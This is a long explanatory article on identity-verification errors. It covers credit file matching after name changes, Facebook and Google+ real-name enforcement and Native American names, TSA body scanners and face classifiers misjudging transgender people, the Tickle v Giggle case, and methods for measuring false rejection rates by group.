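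The models tested on the data flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger honest applicants. Fraud was about twice as common in the older group, and the results don't show how much any single feature contributed. The dataset doesn't record gender identity or recent name changes, so the same test can't be run for either.

### Credit files after a name change

A credit bureau can make both kinds of error about the same person. Lenders regularly send it reports on their customers, which it assigns to files by comparing names, addresses, dates of birth and, in the United States, Social Security numbers. If it puts two people's accounts in one file, a father's missed payments can lower his son's score. It may also start a second file for someone whose name has changed if it fails to connect the new name with the old one.

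Suppose somebody has three credit accounts that are 12 years, eight years and one year old. They change their name, and the newest lender is the first to update its records. If the bureau puts that account in a new file, a bank that searches for the new name finds only the one-year-old account, instead of three accounts with an average age of seven years. The person's credit score may fall or disappear, even though they have paid every bill. A fraud classifier can also flag the short file as an invented identity, because invented identities tend to have little history too.

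Marriage and transition can cause mismatches in different parts of a name. People often change their surname when they marry, so an engineer might write a rule that accepts a new surname if the first name and date of birth stay the same. This rule would fail for a trans man who changes his first name from Anna to Leo and keeps his surname. Giving more weight to the Social Security number would help both groups, because it normally stays the same.

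After joining the two files, the bureau needs to keep the old name to recognise late reports from lenders that haven't updated their records. If it also prints that name on the credit report, every landlord or lender who reads the report can learn that the person has transitioned. The bureau could avoid this by using the old name only for matching.

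## What happened when platforms enforced real names?

A social network usually has no official record to check a new member's name against, so to enforce real names it has to judge whether a name looks real and ask for proof when it has doubts. Google and Facebook both did this under real-name policies, which required users to appear under the name they used in daily life or on official documents. Google dropped its policy after three years, while Facebook kept its policy but changed how it enforced it.

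### Google+

Google opened its social network, Google+, in late June 2011 and asked people to use the name that friends, family or colleagues usually called them. In July it began suspending accounts, including those of people with well-known nicknames, only one name, or a name written in two scripts. One belonged to the engineer Limor Fried, who had included her nickname "LadyAda" in her name. Google also suspended the account of the actor William Shatner, whose name looks ordinary.

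The rule was hard to apply because Google couldn't check what people's friends called them. Google's own example allowed Charles Jones Jr. to appear as Chuck Jones or Junior Jones, so a legal document wouldn't settle every case. Google made the final decision, and critics complained that it made exceptions for celebrities who used pseudonyms or single names. Under the written rule, an Indonesian with only one name had at least as good a claim as a singer with a stage name.

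Google relaxed its real-name rule for Google+ in stages. In August 2011 it added a grace period before suspension, and in October an executive promised support for pseudonyms. In January 2012 the company widened its support for "established" pseudonyms, without making clear what counted as established. It dropped all restrictions on names in July 2014. Google also had commercial reasons for wanting real names, so the reversal doesn't show that the rule had failed to stop spam. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had described Google+ as an identity service on which other Google products would depend.

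### How Facebook decided that a name was fake

In 2005, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook computed "a percentage of realness" for each person and removed anyone below a threshold. In 2015, a spokesperson told Colorlines that Facebook relied on reports from other users to find fake names and did not search for them itself. Some cases suggest that software was still involved, at least when people typed in a name.

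Dezbah Bahee's first name, which is on her birth certificate, means "warrior" in Navajo. When she tried to join Facebook in about 2009, she got a message that nicknames were not allowed, so she signed up with the nickname "Dezzie" instead. Several other women called Dezbah described the same problem. No other user could have reported them before they had accounts, so an automatic check must have rejected the name.

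Shirley Thunder Horse joined Facebook in 2008 under the Lakota form of her surname, Tasunke Wakinyan. A year later she tried to switch to the English form on her birth certificate, and Facebook rejected it as fake. A filter that looks for English dictionary words would behave this way, because it would recognise "thunder" and "horse" but not the Lakota words for them.

It is often impossible to tell why an existing account was flagged. Global Voices, an international network of writers, reported that Sands Fish, an MIT graduate student, received an automated message giving him seven days to submit state-issued ID. Global Voices supposed that software had found his name odd, but a report from another user could have triggered the same message.

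When an account was in doubt, Facebook employees checked the person's documents by hand. Colorlines pointed out that a reviewer in Germany might never have seen a Shoshone surname such as Has No Horse and could easily take it for a joke. Like a name filter, the reviewer would have mistaken a real name for a fake one because it was unfamiliar.

Some users also had trouble supplying the documents Facebook required. Chase Iron Eyes, a lawyer from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, sent in his tribal ID twice. He could vote in North Dakota with it, but Facebook wanted a state ID. Juliana Brown Eyes, a musician on the Pine Ridge Reservation, had no easy access to a scanner. She was about to get married, so she called herself Juliana Clifford on Facebook until she could buy a scanner.

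Even people who passed the check could end up with the wrong name. Facebook listed Lance Browneyes as Lance Brown for two days, until he threatened to sue. It accepted Juliana Brown Eyes-Clifford only as "BrownEyes-Clifford". In 2011 it had restored the novelist Salman Rushdie's account under Ahmed, a first name he hardly used, before agreeing to use Salman.

Bogado traced these problems back to at least 2009, when Facebook deactivated the account of Parmelee Kills The Enemy. In October 2014, around Columbus Day, it locked out Shane and Jacqui Creepingbear. Friends in the technology industry contacted the company for them, and the couple soon had their accounts back. Shane Creepingbear said their accounts now had "administrative shields", so that nobody would question their names again.

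Dana Lone Hill had no such contacts. After she sent in her documents, Facebook asked for more in an automated email, and she took this to mean credit cards and Social Security numbers. On the day Colorlines published her story, Facebook restored her account and told her that it had suspended her by mistake.

Colorlines interviewed 42 Native Americans about Facebook's name rules, and more than a dozen had changed their names on the site. Most of these people now used names like "James Johnson" or "Sarah Brown", and all of them said Facebook had never disabled an account under such a name. The policy had led them to replace their real names with fake ones. But Colorlines sought out people who had had trouble with the rules, so its interviews can't show how common the problem was.

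### Hostile users and the report button

In September 2014, Facebook began locking drag performers, including Sister Roma and Lil Miss Hot Mess, out of their accounts. It suggested that they use fan pages instead, but the Los Angeles Times (2014) noted that a fan page is not the same as a regular account.

Cox (2014), then Facebook's chief product officer, explained that one person had reported several hundred of these accounts as fake. He apologised to drag queens, drag kings, transgender people and others, and said they could go back to using the site as before. The rule did not change, as MPR News' *Facebook apologizes for name policy that affected LGBT community* (2014) pointed out, but Cox promised to enforce it more carefully.

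Someone may also have reported Lone Hill out of malice. A user called Pale Horse boasted on a Facebook page of Pioneer Little Europe, a white separatist group, that he had targeted her. The boast doesn't prove that his report caused the suspension. Iron Eyes, who had organised a march against the same movement, suspected that its supporters had reported him too but couldn't prove it.

In October 2015, the Nameless Coalition, an alliance of dozens of groups, sent Facebook a letter about its real names policy. In the letter, published by ACLU of Northern California (2015), the coalition complained that users could file unlimited reports, as fast as they wanted, without evidence. Groups in South and Southeast Asia and the Middle East had organised campaigns of false reports, sometimes on Facebook itself. ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook, It's Time to Fix Your Real Names Policy* called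 the result a "heckler's veto".

An essay from The Open University describes a similar case in India. A woman called Preetha had tried to drop a part of her name that marked her social class, and another user used Facebook's name rules against her. The essay blames both the user and the rules, since the rules gave him the means to do this.

It helps to separate the two parts of the error. An honest person loses an account this way only if somebody reports the name and a reviewer then wrongly rejects it. For any group of honest users,

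share locked out = share reported × share of those reported whom reviewers wrongly reject

Suppose a site has 2,000 honest members with two-word surnames, and its reviewers wrongly reject 10% of those they examine. If other users report 1% of the group in a year, two people lose their accounts. If a hostile campaign reports everyone in the group, 200 people lose their accounts even though the reviewers' error rate is the same, because the attackers have chosen whom the reviewers examine.

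Reporting an account also takes far less time than recovering one. Sending a report takes perhaps a minute, while Lone Hill spent most of a week getting her account back. Better judgement by reviewers would reduce the damage, and so would limits on how many reports one user can send.

### What the coalition won

The coalition wanted Facebook to abolish the real-name policy and asked for five changes in the meantime. Schultz (2015) replied for the company at the end of October, and *Community Support FYI* (Osofsky and Gage, 2015) announced changes in December.

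| The coalition's request | Facebook's reply in October | What Facebook had announced by December |
|---|---|---|
| Allow pseudonyms where a person's everyday name would put them in danger or the law protects pseudonyms | Kept the rule, but suggested Pages for some activists, since a Page can hide who runs it | A form for explaining "special circumstances" |
| Make people who report a name give evidence | Agreed to ask them for more information | New questions about why they were reporting the name |
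| Let people confirm their name without government ID | Already accepted items such as library cards and magazine labels | A longer list of accepted documents |
| Explain how ID is stored and let people send it encrypted | Promised encrypted storage and deletion shortly after 30 days | Extra security for documents |
| Offer a proper appeal | Employees already helped people confirm their names | Seven days of access while someone confirms or updates their name |

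The seven days of access were probably the most useful change for people Facebook had flagged by mistake, because they could keep using their accounts while they looked for documents. Before that, Lone Hill and others had lost access before they could argue their case.

The questions for reporters were a weaker remedy because a hostile user can lie when answering them, though they do slow down someone who wants to report several hundred people. Neither Schultz nor Osofsky and Gage mentioned a limit on the number of reports. The new questions and the "special circumstances" form also began as small tests in the United States, although the coalition had described abuse of the report button in several other parts of the world.

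Accepting a library card doesn't help someone whose card shows their legal name, a point the coalition made about transgender people in particular. For victims of domestic violence, a successful appeal could be more dangerous than losing the account. EFF, a digital-rights group that had signed the letter, said Facebook had restored some accounts under the owners' legal names, which allowed attackers to find these victims.

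### Testing Facebook's numbers

Cox wrote that Facebook processed several hundred thousand reports of fake names every week and that 99% of them concerned "bad actors doing bad things". If there were 300,000 reports a week, even the other 1% would be 3,000 reports, or about 156,000 a year.

Cox did not explain how Facebook calculated the 99%. If it counted everyone who failed to prove their name as a bad actor, the figure was too high, like LinkedIn's count of its own mistakes. In that case, if only one in five honest people passed the document check, the true share of bad actors would be 95%.

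The average also explains why nobody noticed the attack on the drag performers. If 500 false reports arrived in one week on top of the usual 300,000, the share of correct reports would fall only from 99.0% to 98.8%. Cox said the company had missed the pattern because of the volume of reports.

No platform has published error rates by group for its name enforcement, so outsiders can't tell how much more often Facebook wrongly locked out Lakota users than other people.

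Schultz gave a different figure, saying that people using names other than their own were eight times as likely as other Facebook users to commit bullying, harassment or other abuse. According to the letter, the figure came from profiles that other users had reported and whose owners Facebook had then asked to verify their names. Such profiles are a poor sample because people have more reason to report someone who is bothering them.

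An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 2% of users are abusive, whether or not they use their own names. Among 10,000 people with pseudonyms, 200 are abusive and 9,800 are harmless. If other users report 20% of the abusive people (40) and 2% of the harmless ones (196), about 17% of those reported are abusive. That is more than eight times the 2% rate among all users, even though pseudonyms made no difference to behaviour.

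The real difference may still be large, since people who plan to harass or cheat others have a good reason to hide their identity. But even if Schultz's figure is right, most people with pseudonyms could be harmless. If 0.5% of other users are abusive, eight times that rate is 4%, and the other 96% of pseudonymous users have broken only the name rule.

### Do real names reduce abuse?

Facebook defends the policy by arguing that people behave better when their reputation is at stake, and that false names make it easier to impersonate, harass or defraud somebody. Schultz wrote of having seen gay and transgender people bullied by fake and impersonating accounts, so the policy could also help the groups it harmed. The Open University's essay criticizes Facebook and argues that the policy is mainly about business, but it accepts that legal names can make people more accountable.

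The rule also helps moderators, because proving that an account belongs to a scammer can take a long time, while asking for ID is quick and many scammers won't answer. This may be the strongest argument for the policy, but it is much weaker when the only reason for suspicion is an unusual surname than when there are other signs of fraud.

The largest test of whether identification makes people behave better took place in South Korea. From 2007, a law required large websites to verify the identity of commenters, although users could still appear under a nickname. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% in the first year, and that drop may have had other causes. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, partly because it saw no clear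 evidence that the law had reduced illegal posts.

In 2016, however, Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed more than half a million comments on a German petition site and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. People attacking a politician or a company may believe they are in the right and want others to know who said so. But the commenters chose whether to be anonymous, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a site forced everyone to use their name.

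Neither case provides much evidence about impersonation or scams, where a false name is part of the offence. In Global Voices' *Facebook Vows to Improve Real Name Policy* (2015), a coalition member shared Facebook's wish for a respectful site but was disappointed that the company still considered the policy necessary for good behaviour. The evidence on comments and arguments supports the coalition's view more than Facebook's.

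Critics have also questioned the idea that real names are normal in daily life. People in a café can see one another's faces and clothes, but they usually give their names only when they want to get to know someone. Online, a name lets any stranger with a search engine look up a person's past. A real-name rule therefore gives observers more power than they would have in a café. On this view, good behaviour depends mostly on relationships within a community, and threatening to punish a named person is a last resort.

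Critics also argue that Facebook's mistakes followed from its design. The site began as a college directory, where each student had one university email address and one name. Zuckerberg later linked real names to both safety and being easy to find. But someone hiding from a violent former partner is safer if nobody can find them. A transgender person may want one account for relatives who know their old name and another for friends who know their new one, but Facebook's rules allowed only one account.

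This criticism fits some of the cases better than others. Lone Hill was using the name on her birth certificate, so Facebook misapplied its own policy and could have avoided the mistake without changing it. A survivor of abuse who invents a name breaks the policy, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer would lock her out. Better classifiers and better-trained staff can help people like Lone Hill, but Facebook would have to change the policy to help the survivor.

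One such rule, in German law, lets people hide their names from other users but not necessarily from the platform. In 2015, Hamburg's data protection authority ordered Facebook to accept pseudonyms, but a court suspended the order the next year because it thought Irish law applied. In January 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook had to let two users appear under pseudonyms, although it could ask for their real names at sign-up. Both had joined before the EU's current data protection law took effect in May 2018, and the ruling did not settle whether people who joined later could do the same.

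### The other Mark Zuckerberg

In 2023, Facebook began letting people add extra profiles under other names, but it kept the real-name rule for their main profile. Two years later, Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis, sued Meta because it kept disabling his accounts. *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company accused him each time of impersonating a celebrity and not using an "authentic name".

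The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reportedly disables account of attorney Mark S. Zuckerberg* (2011) quoted him as saying that Facebook had refused him an account two years earlier because of his name. He had to send his driving licence, birth certificate and licence to practise law to convince the company that he was a real person. The lawsuit lists nine more suspensions in eight years, five of his business account and four of his personal one. He told Rogelberg that Meta sometimes took four to six months to restore an account, and that it had kept the $11,000 he had spent on advertising.

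The Indiana Lawyer reported that the plaintiff accuses Meta of negligence and breach of contract and has asked the court to stop the company from shutting down his accounts again. Meta told the news site Axios that it had disabled the account by mistake and reinstated it. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

Meta has good reason to look closely at accounts called Mark Zuckerberg, because scammers use the name. One scam promised people money from Facebook's founder, and the office of the lawyer who shares his name received a flood of calls from people trying to collect it. Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts under a celebrity's name, and ten belong to people who really have that name. If a filter flags all 1,000, 99% of its flags are correct, but it also flags all ten of those people.

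A famous name can therefore cause the same trouble as a rare one. People also lose accounts for other reasons. Irish Legal News' *And finally… meta* describes a South Carolina businessman who used Meta's AI assistant to help launch a legal campaign after the company suspended his business pages, though nothing in the article suggests that his name was the problem.

The lawyer's first suspension may have been hard to avoid, but the later ones were not. For each of the nine suspensions in the complaint, Meta made him scan his driving licence and credit card and send videos of his face, and The Indiana Lawyer reports that his account was marked as verified. Meta needed only to record that it had checked his name and consult that record before disabling his account again. If Shane Creepingbear understood his "administrative shield" correctly, Facebook had been able to do this since 2014.

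## How do checks of faces and bodies treat gender-nonconforming people?

Meta asked the lawyer Mark S. Zuckerberg for videos of his face, presumably because a face is harder to fake than a name. But software that examines faces or bodies also depends on assumptions about what is normal, and transgender people and others who don't look typically male or female may not fit them. The effect is clearest in the body scanners at US airports.

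### The blue button and the pink button

Until 2023, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers had to choose a gender for each passenger they scanned. *Aviation Security* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes how the officer judged the passenger's gender by sight and pressed a blue or a pink button. The software then searched the scan for objects under the clothing and marked any suspicious area on a generic outline of a person. Officers usually cleared an alarm by patting down that part of the body.

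The button set whether the software checked a scan against a male or a female body. For some people, either setting could cause a false alarm. If an officer pressed pink for a trans woman who had not had genital surgery, the software could flag her groin as a hidden object. If the officer pressed blue, it could flag her breasts instead.

People whose gender nobody questioned also set off alarms. Officers told GAO that the scanner couldn't handle coarse hair or heavy braids, and that baggy clothes or sequins could also cause alarms. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress in 2019 that Sikhs were virtually guaranteed extra screening because of their turbans. Lead officers at one airport said that anything that differed from the scanner's standard would register as a potential threat. An outlier detector works in a similar way, although the scanner is meant to find weapons and explosives.

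GAO's evidence is what people told its staff, who visited four airports, held 12 discussion groups with officers and interviewed seven outside organisations. Officers in every group said they had seen the machines alarm frequently on transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. GAO reported these three categories together, so its summary doesn't show that every group mentioned transgender passengers. It also warned that the interviews may not represent other airports. Still, the officers' accounts largely matched those of people who had complained about the machines.

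Nobody could say how often this happened, because TSA did not record across all airports the number of alarms, the part of the body they concerned or the kind of passenger who set them off. A yearly survey of some airports did measure alarms and pat-downs, but TSA had not designed it to compare groups of passengers. Officials attributed the lack of data to limited resources, privacy and doubts about its reliability. The privacy concern is serious, because an officer would have to ask or guess which passengers were transgender.

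Few transgender passengers used TSA's helpline for people who need assistance with screening. Staff suggested that these passengers didn't want to attract attention. A low number of complaints could have the same explanation.

Officers defended the alarms by saying they must stop anyone carrying a weapon past the checkpoint, whatever the passenger's gender. That justifies checking an alarm, but not a scanner setting that causes needless alarms. In June 2022, TSA clarified that officers could repeat a scan with the other button if a passenger explained their gender. This saved some people a pat-down, but they had to tell a stranger in a public queue that they were transgender. It didn't help anyone who would set off an alarm with either button.

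### A scanner without the buttons

TSA (2022) announced that it had received $18.6 million to finish and install new software. By June 2023 the software was running at about 340 airports, and officers no longer had to choose a gender. TSA's *Transgender Passengers* states that the change cut the false alarm rate by 50%.

The figure probably comes from a survey of about 20 airports in May and June 2023. According to GAO, half as many passengers received a pat-down with the new software as in the previous year's survey, and the improvement lasted through the 2024 fiscal year. But pat-downs are an imperfect measure of false alarms. TSA had also told officers in 2022 to use less invasive procedures for some alarms, so the software may not explain the whole drop.

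Neither number is specific to transgender passengers. Suppose the old scanner alarms on 100,000 of a million passengers, including half of the 5,000 who are transgender. If new software cuts the total to 50,000 but alarms on just as many transgender passengers as before, TSA can truthfully report a 50% drop. Transgender passengers, though, would have gone from about five times as likely as other people to set off an alarm to more than ten times as likely.

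The real effect was probably better than that. Software that isn't set for a particular sex has to accept a wider range of chests and groins on every passenger, so a trans woman's body should no longer be flagged just because of which button the officer pressed. But an early test at two airports produced more groin pat-downs. TSA told GAO that it had fixed the problem and that later tests found no statistically significant increase.

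GAO has since accepted that TSA collects more data. One new form records whether a passenger has a disability, which lets TSA compare screening times, but GAO mentions no similar field for gender. GAO recommended that TSA assess whether screening complies with TSA's own rules against discrimination, and that recommendation was still open when GAO last updated its status page. TSA planned more software updates for 2026, and these had further reduced alarms in tests.

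TSA has changed its rules for pat-downs after an alarm. It used to choose an officer of the gender the passenger appeared to be, and passengers could ask for an officer of the gender they identified with. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to recognise only two sexes, fixed at conception. Fox News quoted a TSA spokesperson saying the agency changed its pat-down rule to comply. According to internal documents described by the Associated Press, pat-downs now depend on the "biological sex" of both the traveller and the officer, and transgender officers can no longer perform them. An officer in Virginia has sued over the policy.

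In May 2025, the government also replaced "gender" with "sex" throughout TSA's regulations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* (2025). None of these changes requires TSA to bring back the old buttons. But a trans woman who sets off the scanner may now have to let a man pat her down, so each false alarm could be more distressing than in 2022, though she may face fewer of them.

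### Three ways to check a face

Face checks online use three technologies that are easy to confuse.

| Technology | What the software does | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | Labels a face as male or female | It learned from typical male and female faces, and it has no third label |
| Face matching | Compares a selfie with an earlier photo, such as the one on a passport | Hormones or surgery may have changed the face since then |
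| Age estimation | Estimates a person's age from a photo | Hormones affect skin and facial hair, which also change with age |

Only the first of these tries to determine gender, but transition can affect all three.

The best-known measurements of how gender classification treats transgender people come from a 2019 study by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues. They ran commercial services on Instagram photos that people had labelled with hashtags such as #woman or #transman. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reproduces the share that each service classified correctly:

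| Service | Women | Men | Trans women | Trans men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

SciTechDaily reported that such systems misclassified transgender people "more than one third of the time". In this table, only Amazon's error rate for trans men is that high. The services never classified non-binary people correctly, because "male" and "female" were the only answers available. More training photos would improve the results for trans men but not for non-binary people, who would still have no category.

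Suppose 100,000 women, 1,000 of them transgender, applied to a women-only site that used a classifier with the average error rates in the table. The classifier would wrongly reject 127 trans women and about 1,680 cisgender women, whose gender matches the sex registered at their birth. A trans woman would be more than seven times as likely as a cisgender woman to be rejected, but 93% of the rejected women would be cisgender.

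Results also depend on which photos the researchers use. *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery* tested classifiers on photos of trans women before and after this surgery. The software labelled them male in 47% of the photos taken before surgery, compared with an average error of about 13% for trans women in the Instagram study. The difference may be because people who seek this surgery have more masculine faces to begin with, and because people on Instagram can choose flattering pictures. After surgery, the software labelled the women female in 98% of photos, the same as for the cisgender women in the comparison group.

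The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest because IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender classification from its face service. Newer measurements are so scarce that *Fairness through Feedback* still used the 2019 table in 2025.

### Matching a face that has changed

A face matcher turns each photo into a list of numbers, compares the two lists and accepts the person if the similarity score is above a threshold. It doesn't need information about gender to do this. Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarised a talk by Patrick Grother, who tests these systems at the US standards institute NIST. Grother reported that accuracy is close to 100%, but only under good conditions, including a recent, unaltered photo.

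Even a recent photo may no longer match a person's face if it was taken before transition. ISSM's *Hormonal Therapy Changes Facial Features in Transgender Patients, Study Finds* describes Dutch research in which trans men's and trans women's faces changed within a year of starting hormones. Karl Ricanek, a face recognition researcher, has said that hormones can alter skin density and blood vessels enough to cause errors in the software, according to Biometric Update's *Days of facial recognition discussions uncover a tricky future for policymakers*.

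A modest drop in similarity can cause a large rise in false rejections. Suppose that when a site compares two photos of the same person, the similarity scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the site accepts anything above 0.60. If the scores are normally distributed, it wrongly refuses 0.6% of people. If hormones lower the average for one group to 0.70, it refuses 10.6% of that group, about 17 times the rate. The site could lower the threshold, but then more impostors would get in.

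Ricanek's team tested face matching on YouTube videos in which people had documented their hormone therapy. *Periocular biometrics* (2023), a survey of recognition methods that use the area around the eyes, reports that face matchers began to fail after only a few months of treatment. Software that used only the area around the eyes did much better than software that used the whole face, presumably because hormones change the eye area less.

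This result was measured, but on few people and with old software. The survey reports more than 1.2 million images in the collection, while Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people, left dataset exposed* reports 10,000 images of 38 people. Even with a million images, 38 people would be a small sample. Ricanek also hadn't obtained everyone's consent, and other researchers found that the dataset remained available through a Dropbox link until April 2021. TSA's privacy concern applies here too, since measuring errors on transgender people means collecting data that could expose them.

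Current matchers probably perform better. *Plastic Surgery* (2020) found that surgery affected matchers based on deep learning less than it had affected the older methods tested earlier. In an example from Grother's talk, software failed to match John Lennon in 2014 but succeeded in 2025. But neither result concerns hormone therapy, and a comparable test of current matchers on faces before and after hormones is hard to find.

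Replacing the photo on file solves the problem, at least until the face changes again. But if a bank requires a successful match with the old photo before customers can replace it, the people who most need a new photo can't add one.

Non-binary people who haven't changed their faces medically should match their photos as well as anyone else. People who wear heavy make-up or a beard only some of the time may match less reliably, whatever their gender.

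There is less evidence on age estimation than on the other two checks. A 25-year-old trans man who has just started testosterone may have the smooth skin of a teenage boy, so a site for adults could misclassify him as a minor. In 2024, NIST found that age estimators nearly always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's, but its results don't show how large the errors are for transgender people. When someone looks too young, sites often ask for an ID document instead, and a transgender person's document may still show an old name and photo.

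### Tickle v Giggle

A check can also work as its owner intended and still exclude someone unlawfully. Sall Grover ran Giggle, an Australian app, as a "women-only safe space". New users had to upload a selfie, and software from another company, Kairos, assessed whether the face was a woman's. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose birth certificate records her as female, passed this check in February 2021.

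Grover had set the software to admit doubtful cases, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024). She or a colleague could look at the selfies later and remove anyone admitted by mistake. Between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day, and the court thought Grover probably had a backlog and reached Tickle's photo about seven months late. She did not remember the photo, but she usually went through large numbers of selfies quickly and blocked anyone who looked male to her.

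Tickle then used the app's contact form to try to find out what had happened, but messages from blocked users never reached Giggle. Blocked users could also send emails, but Grover testified that at times hundreds or thousands of emails arrived from "males", and that her team routinely deleted them or left them unread. Grover did reply to Tickle once, offering to look into the problem and asking for her phone number, but Giggle never restored her access. An appeal process like this will miss most mistakes, because staff will assume that a complaint from a woman Giggle has mistaken for a man is from a man.

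In August 2024, Justice Bromwich ruled that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cisgender women, and he awarded her A$10,000. He rejected her claim of direct discrimination because Tickle hadn't proved that Grover knew she was transgender. On the evidence, her exclusion was probably "a byproduct of excluding those who were perceived as being men".

Both sides appealed, and in May 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia went further than the earlier ruling. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), they found that Giggle had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, first by removing her because of her appearance and then by refusing to let her back in. They doubled the damages to A$20,000. Justice Perry explained that discrimination can be direct even if the person responsible doesn't know that the other person is transgender.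 An Australian company that screens faces for gender may therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that its software didn't detect, and its staff didn't know, that a user was transgender. The judges stressed, however, that Giggle had not relied on the law's general exemptions, so another single-sex service might have a defence.

On 10 September 2026, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal by Giggle. According to Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), the court saw "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the provision allowing special measures for equality between men and women. The blog's author thinks that reading is wrong, and notes that such a refusal sets no binding precedent.

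Whether Tickle was a false positive depends on which rule is applied. Grover's rule excluded everyone whose sex at birth was male, so by that rule the software made the mistake and Grover corrected it. But under Australian law as the courts interpreted it, Grover made the mistake. Better software can't settle that disagreement, because it would only apply one side's rule more consistently. A cisgender woman with a masculine face would be a false positive by either rule, and she could easily be excluded after a quick look at her selfie. The evidence in court didn't show how many such women Giggle had blocked.

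Grover had reasons for the check. She testified that large numbers of men had tried to get onto the app. She had also told Tickle on Twitter, before either knew there would be a dispute, that many women valued female spaces for their camaraderie and safety. In August 2022 she took the app offline after a wave of one-star reviews from users she described as male. Some of the people she called men may have been transgender women, since she did not distinguish between the two.

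Companies often add human reviewers to catch a classifier's mistakes. The full title of the law firm Sparke Helmore's article *Not a giggling matter* calls the human in the loop "part of the problem", because the software had let Tickle in and the reviewer, Grover, shut her out. Like Facebook's reviewers assessing Lakota names, Grover had to judge by what looked familiar to her.

Six days after the High Court's decision, a tribunal in New South Wales ruled on a check of names rather than faces. A health service employee, known in the case as HGY, had applied for a transfer and had to disclose any previous names. The answer revealed to a colleague on the interview panel that HGY was transgender. The tribunal awarded HGY A$35,000 for indirect discrimination, a decision that Law and Religion Australia also considers wrong. The case suggests that a check can harm an honest person even if they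 pass it.

### Drivers and dating apps

Uber periodically asks drivers for a selfie and compares it with the photo on file. It wants to catch people who lend or sell their accounts to drivers it hasn't vetted, which puts passengers at risk, so it treats a mismatch as a sign that someone else is using the account. In 2018, CNBC reported that Uber had suspended some transgender drivers because their selfies didn't match their older photos.

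The reports came from individual drivers, so they can't show how common the problem was. Uber's figures don't show it either. When Uber introduced the check in 2016, it said more than 99% of drivers in its trial had eventually passed. If 0.5% of drivers were transgender and every one of them failed, the pass rate could still be above 99%.

Transgender people have also complained that dating apps such as Tinder locked them out. These apps have good reason to check faces, because scammers often use stolen photos to pose as other people. Some users who lost accounts suspected that hostile users had reported them, as happened to the drag performers on Facebook, so face checks may not have caused every lockout.

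### People with facial differences

In 2025, people with facial differences, such as birthmarks, scars or conditions that affect the shape of the face, reported that verification software had rejected them. One of them, Autumn Gardiner, told WIRED that the system at a Connecticut licensing office kept rejecting her photo when she went to update her driving licence after getting married. Nobody doubted her gender or suspected her of being an impostor.

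An online identity check usually has several steps, and a facial difference can cause trouble at each of them. The software first looks for a face in the picture, and it may miss one whose eyes, nose and mouth are arranged unusually. The person may then have to blink, smile or turn their head to prove that they aren't holding up a photograph, which someone with facial paralysis may be unable to do. Finally, the software compares the selfie with the document.

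The errors add up because a person has to pass every step. If each of three steps wrongly refuses 2% of people, and the errors are independent, about 6% fail overall. If each step refuses 10% of people with a particular condition, 27% of them fail.

For most transgender people, the problem arises at the last step, when the software compares their face with the photo on file, and a new photo can fix it. Someone born with a facial difference may look exactly like their passport photo, but the software may fail to detect their face before the comparison, so a new photo won't help. They need software that recognises more kinds of faces, or a way to prove their identity without a face scan.

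Like the drivers' accounts, these reports show that the failure happens, but not how often. A company that logs only "no face found" can't tell a person with a facial difference from someone who pointed the camera at the ceiling.

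## How can errors on a small group be measured?

To measure how often an identity check rejects honest people, a tester has to know which rejected people were genuine. The US General Services Administration, which runs the federal sign-in service Login.gov, began such a study in 2023. It recruited 3,991 people, who photographed their identity cards and faces with their own phones, once for each of five commercial identity-proofing products.

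In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) counted a false rejection whenever a product refused a genuine person, whichever step went wrong. The team reviewed every attempt by hand to keep fraud out of the data. The products appear under code names.

| Product | False rejection rate | Range allowed for chance | Groups outside the range |
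|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones (both rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Even the best product refused one in ten genuine people. Hedgehog refused more than half, but the study's test found no group that it treated differently from the rest.

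The ranges are there because some differences between groups arise by chance. The study compared 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone. Testing each group separately, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would wrongly accuse about half of all fair products if the 13 tests were independent. Fatima and colleagues therefore used a method called the bootstrap to set a single margin for each product:

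1. Draw people at random from the sample until the new sample is as large as the original. Each person goes back into the pool after being drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Work out each group's false rejection rate in the new sample and compare it with the group's original rate.
3. Record the largest change in any group.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and use as the margin the change that only 2.5% of the rounds exceeded.

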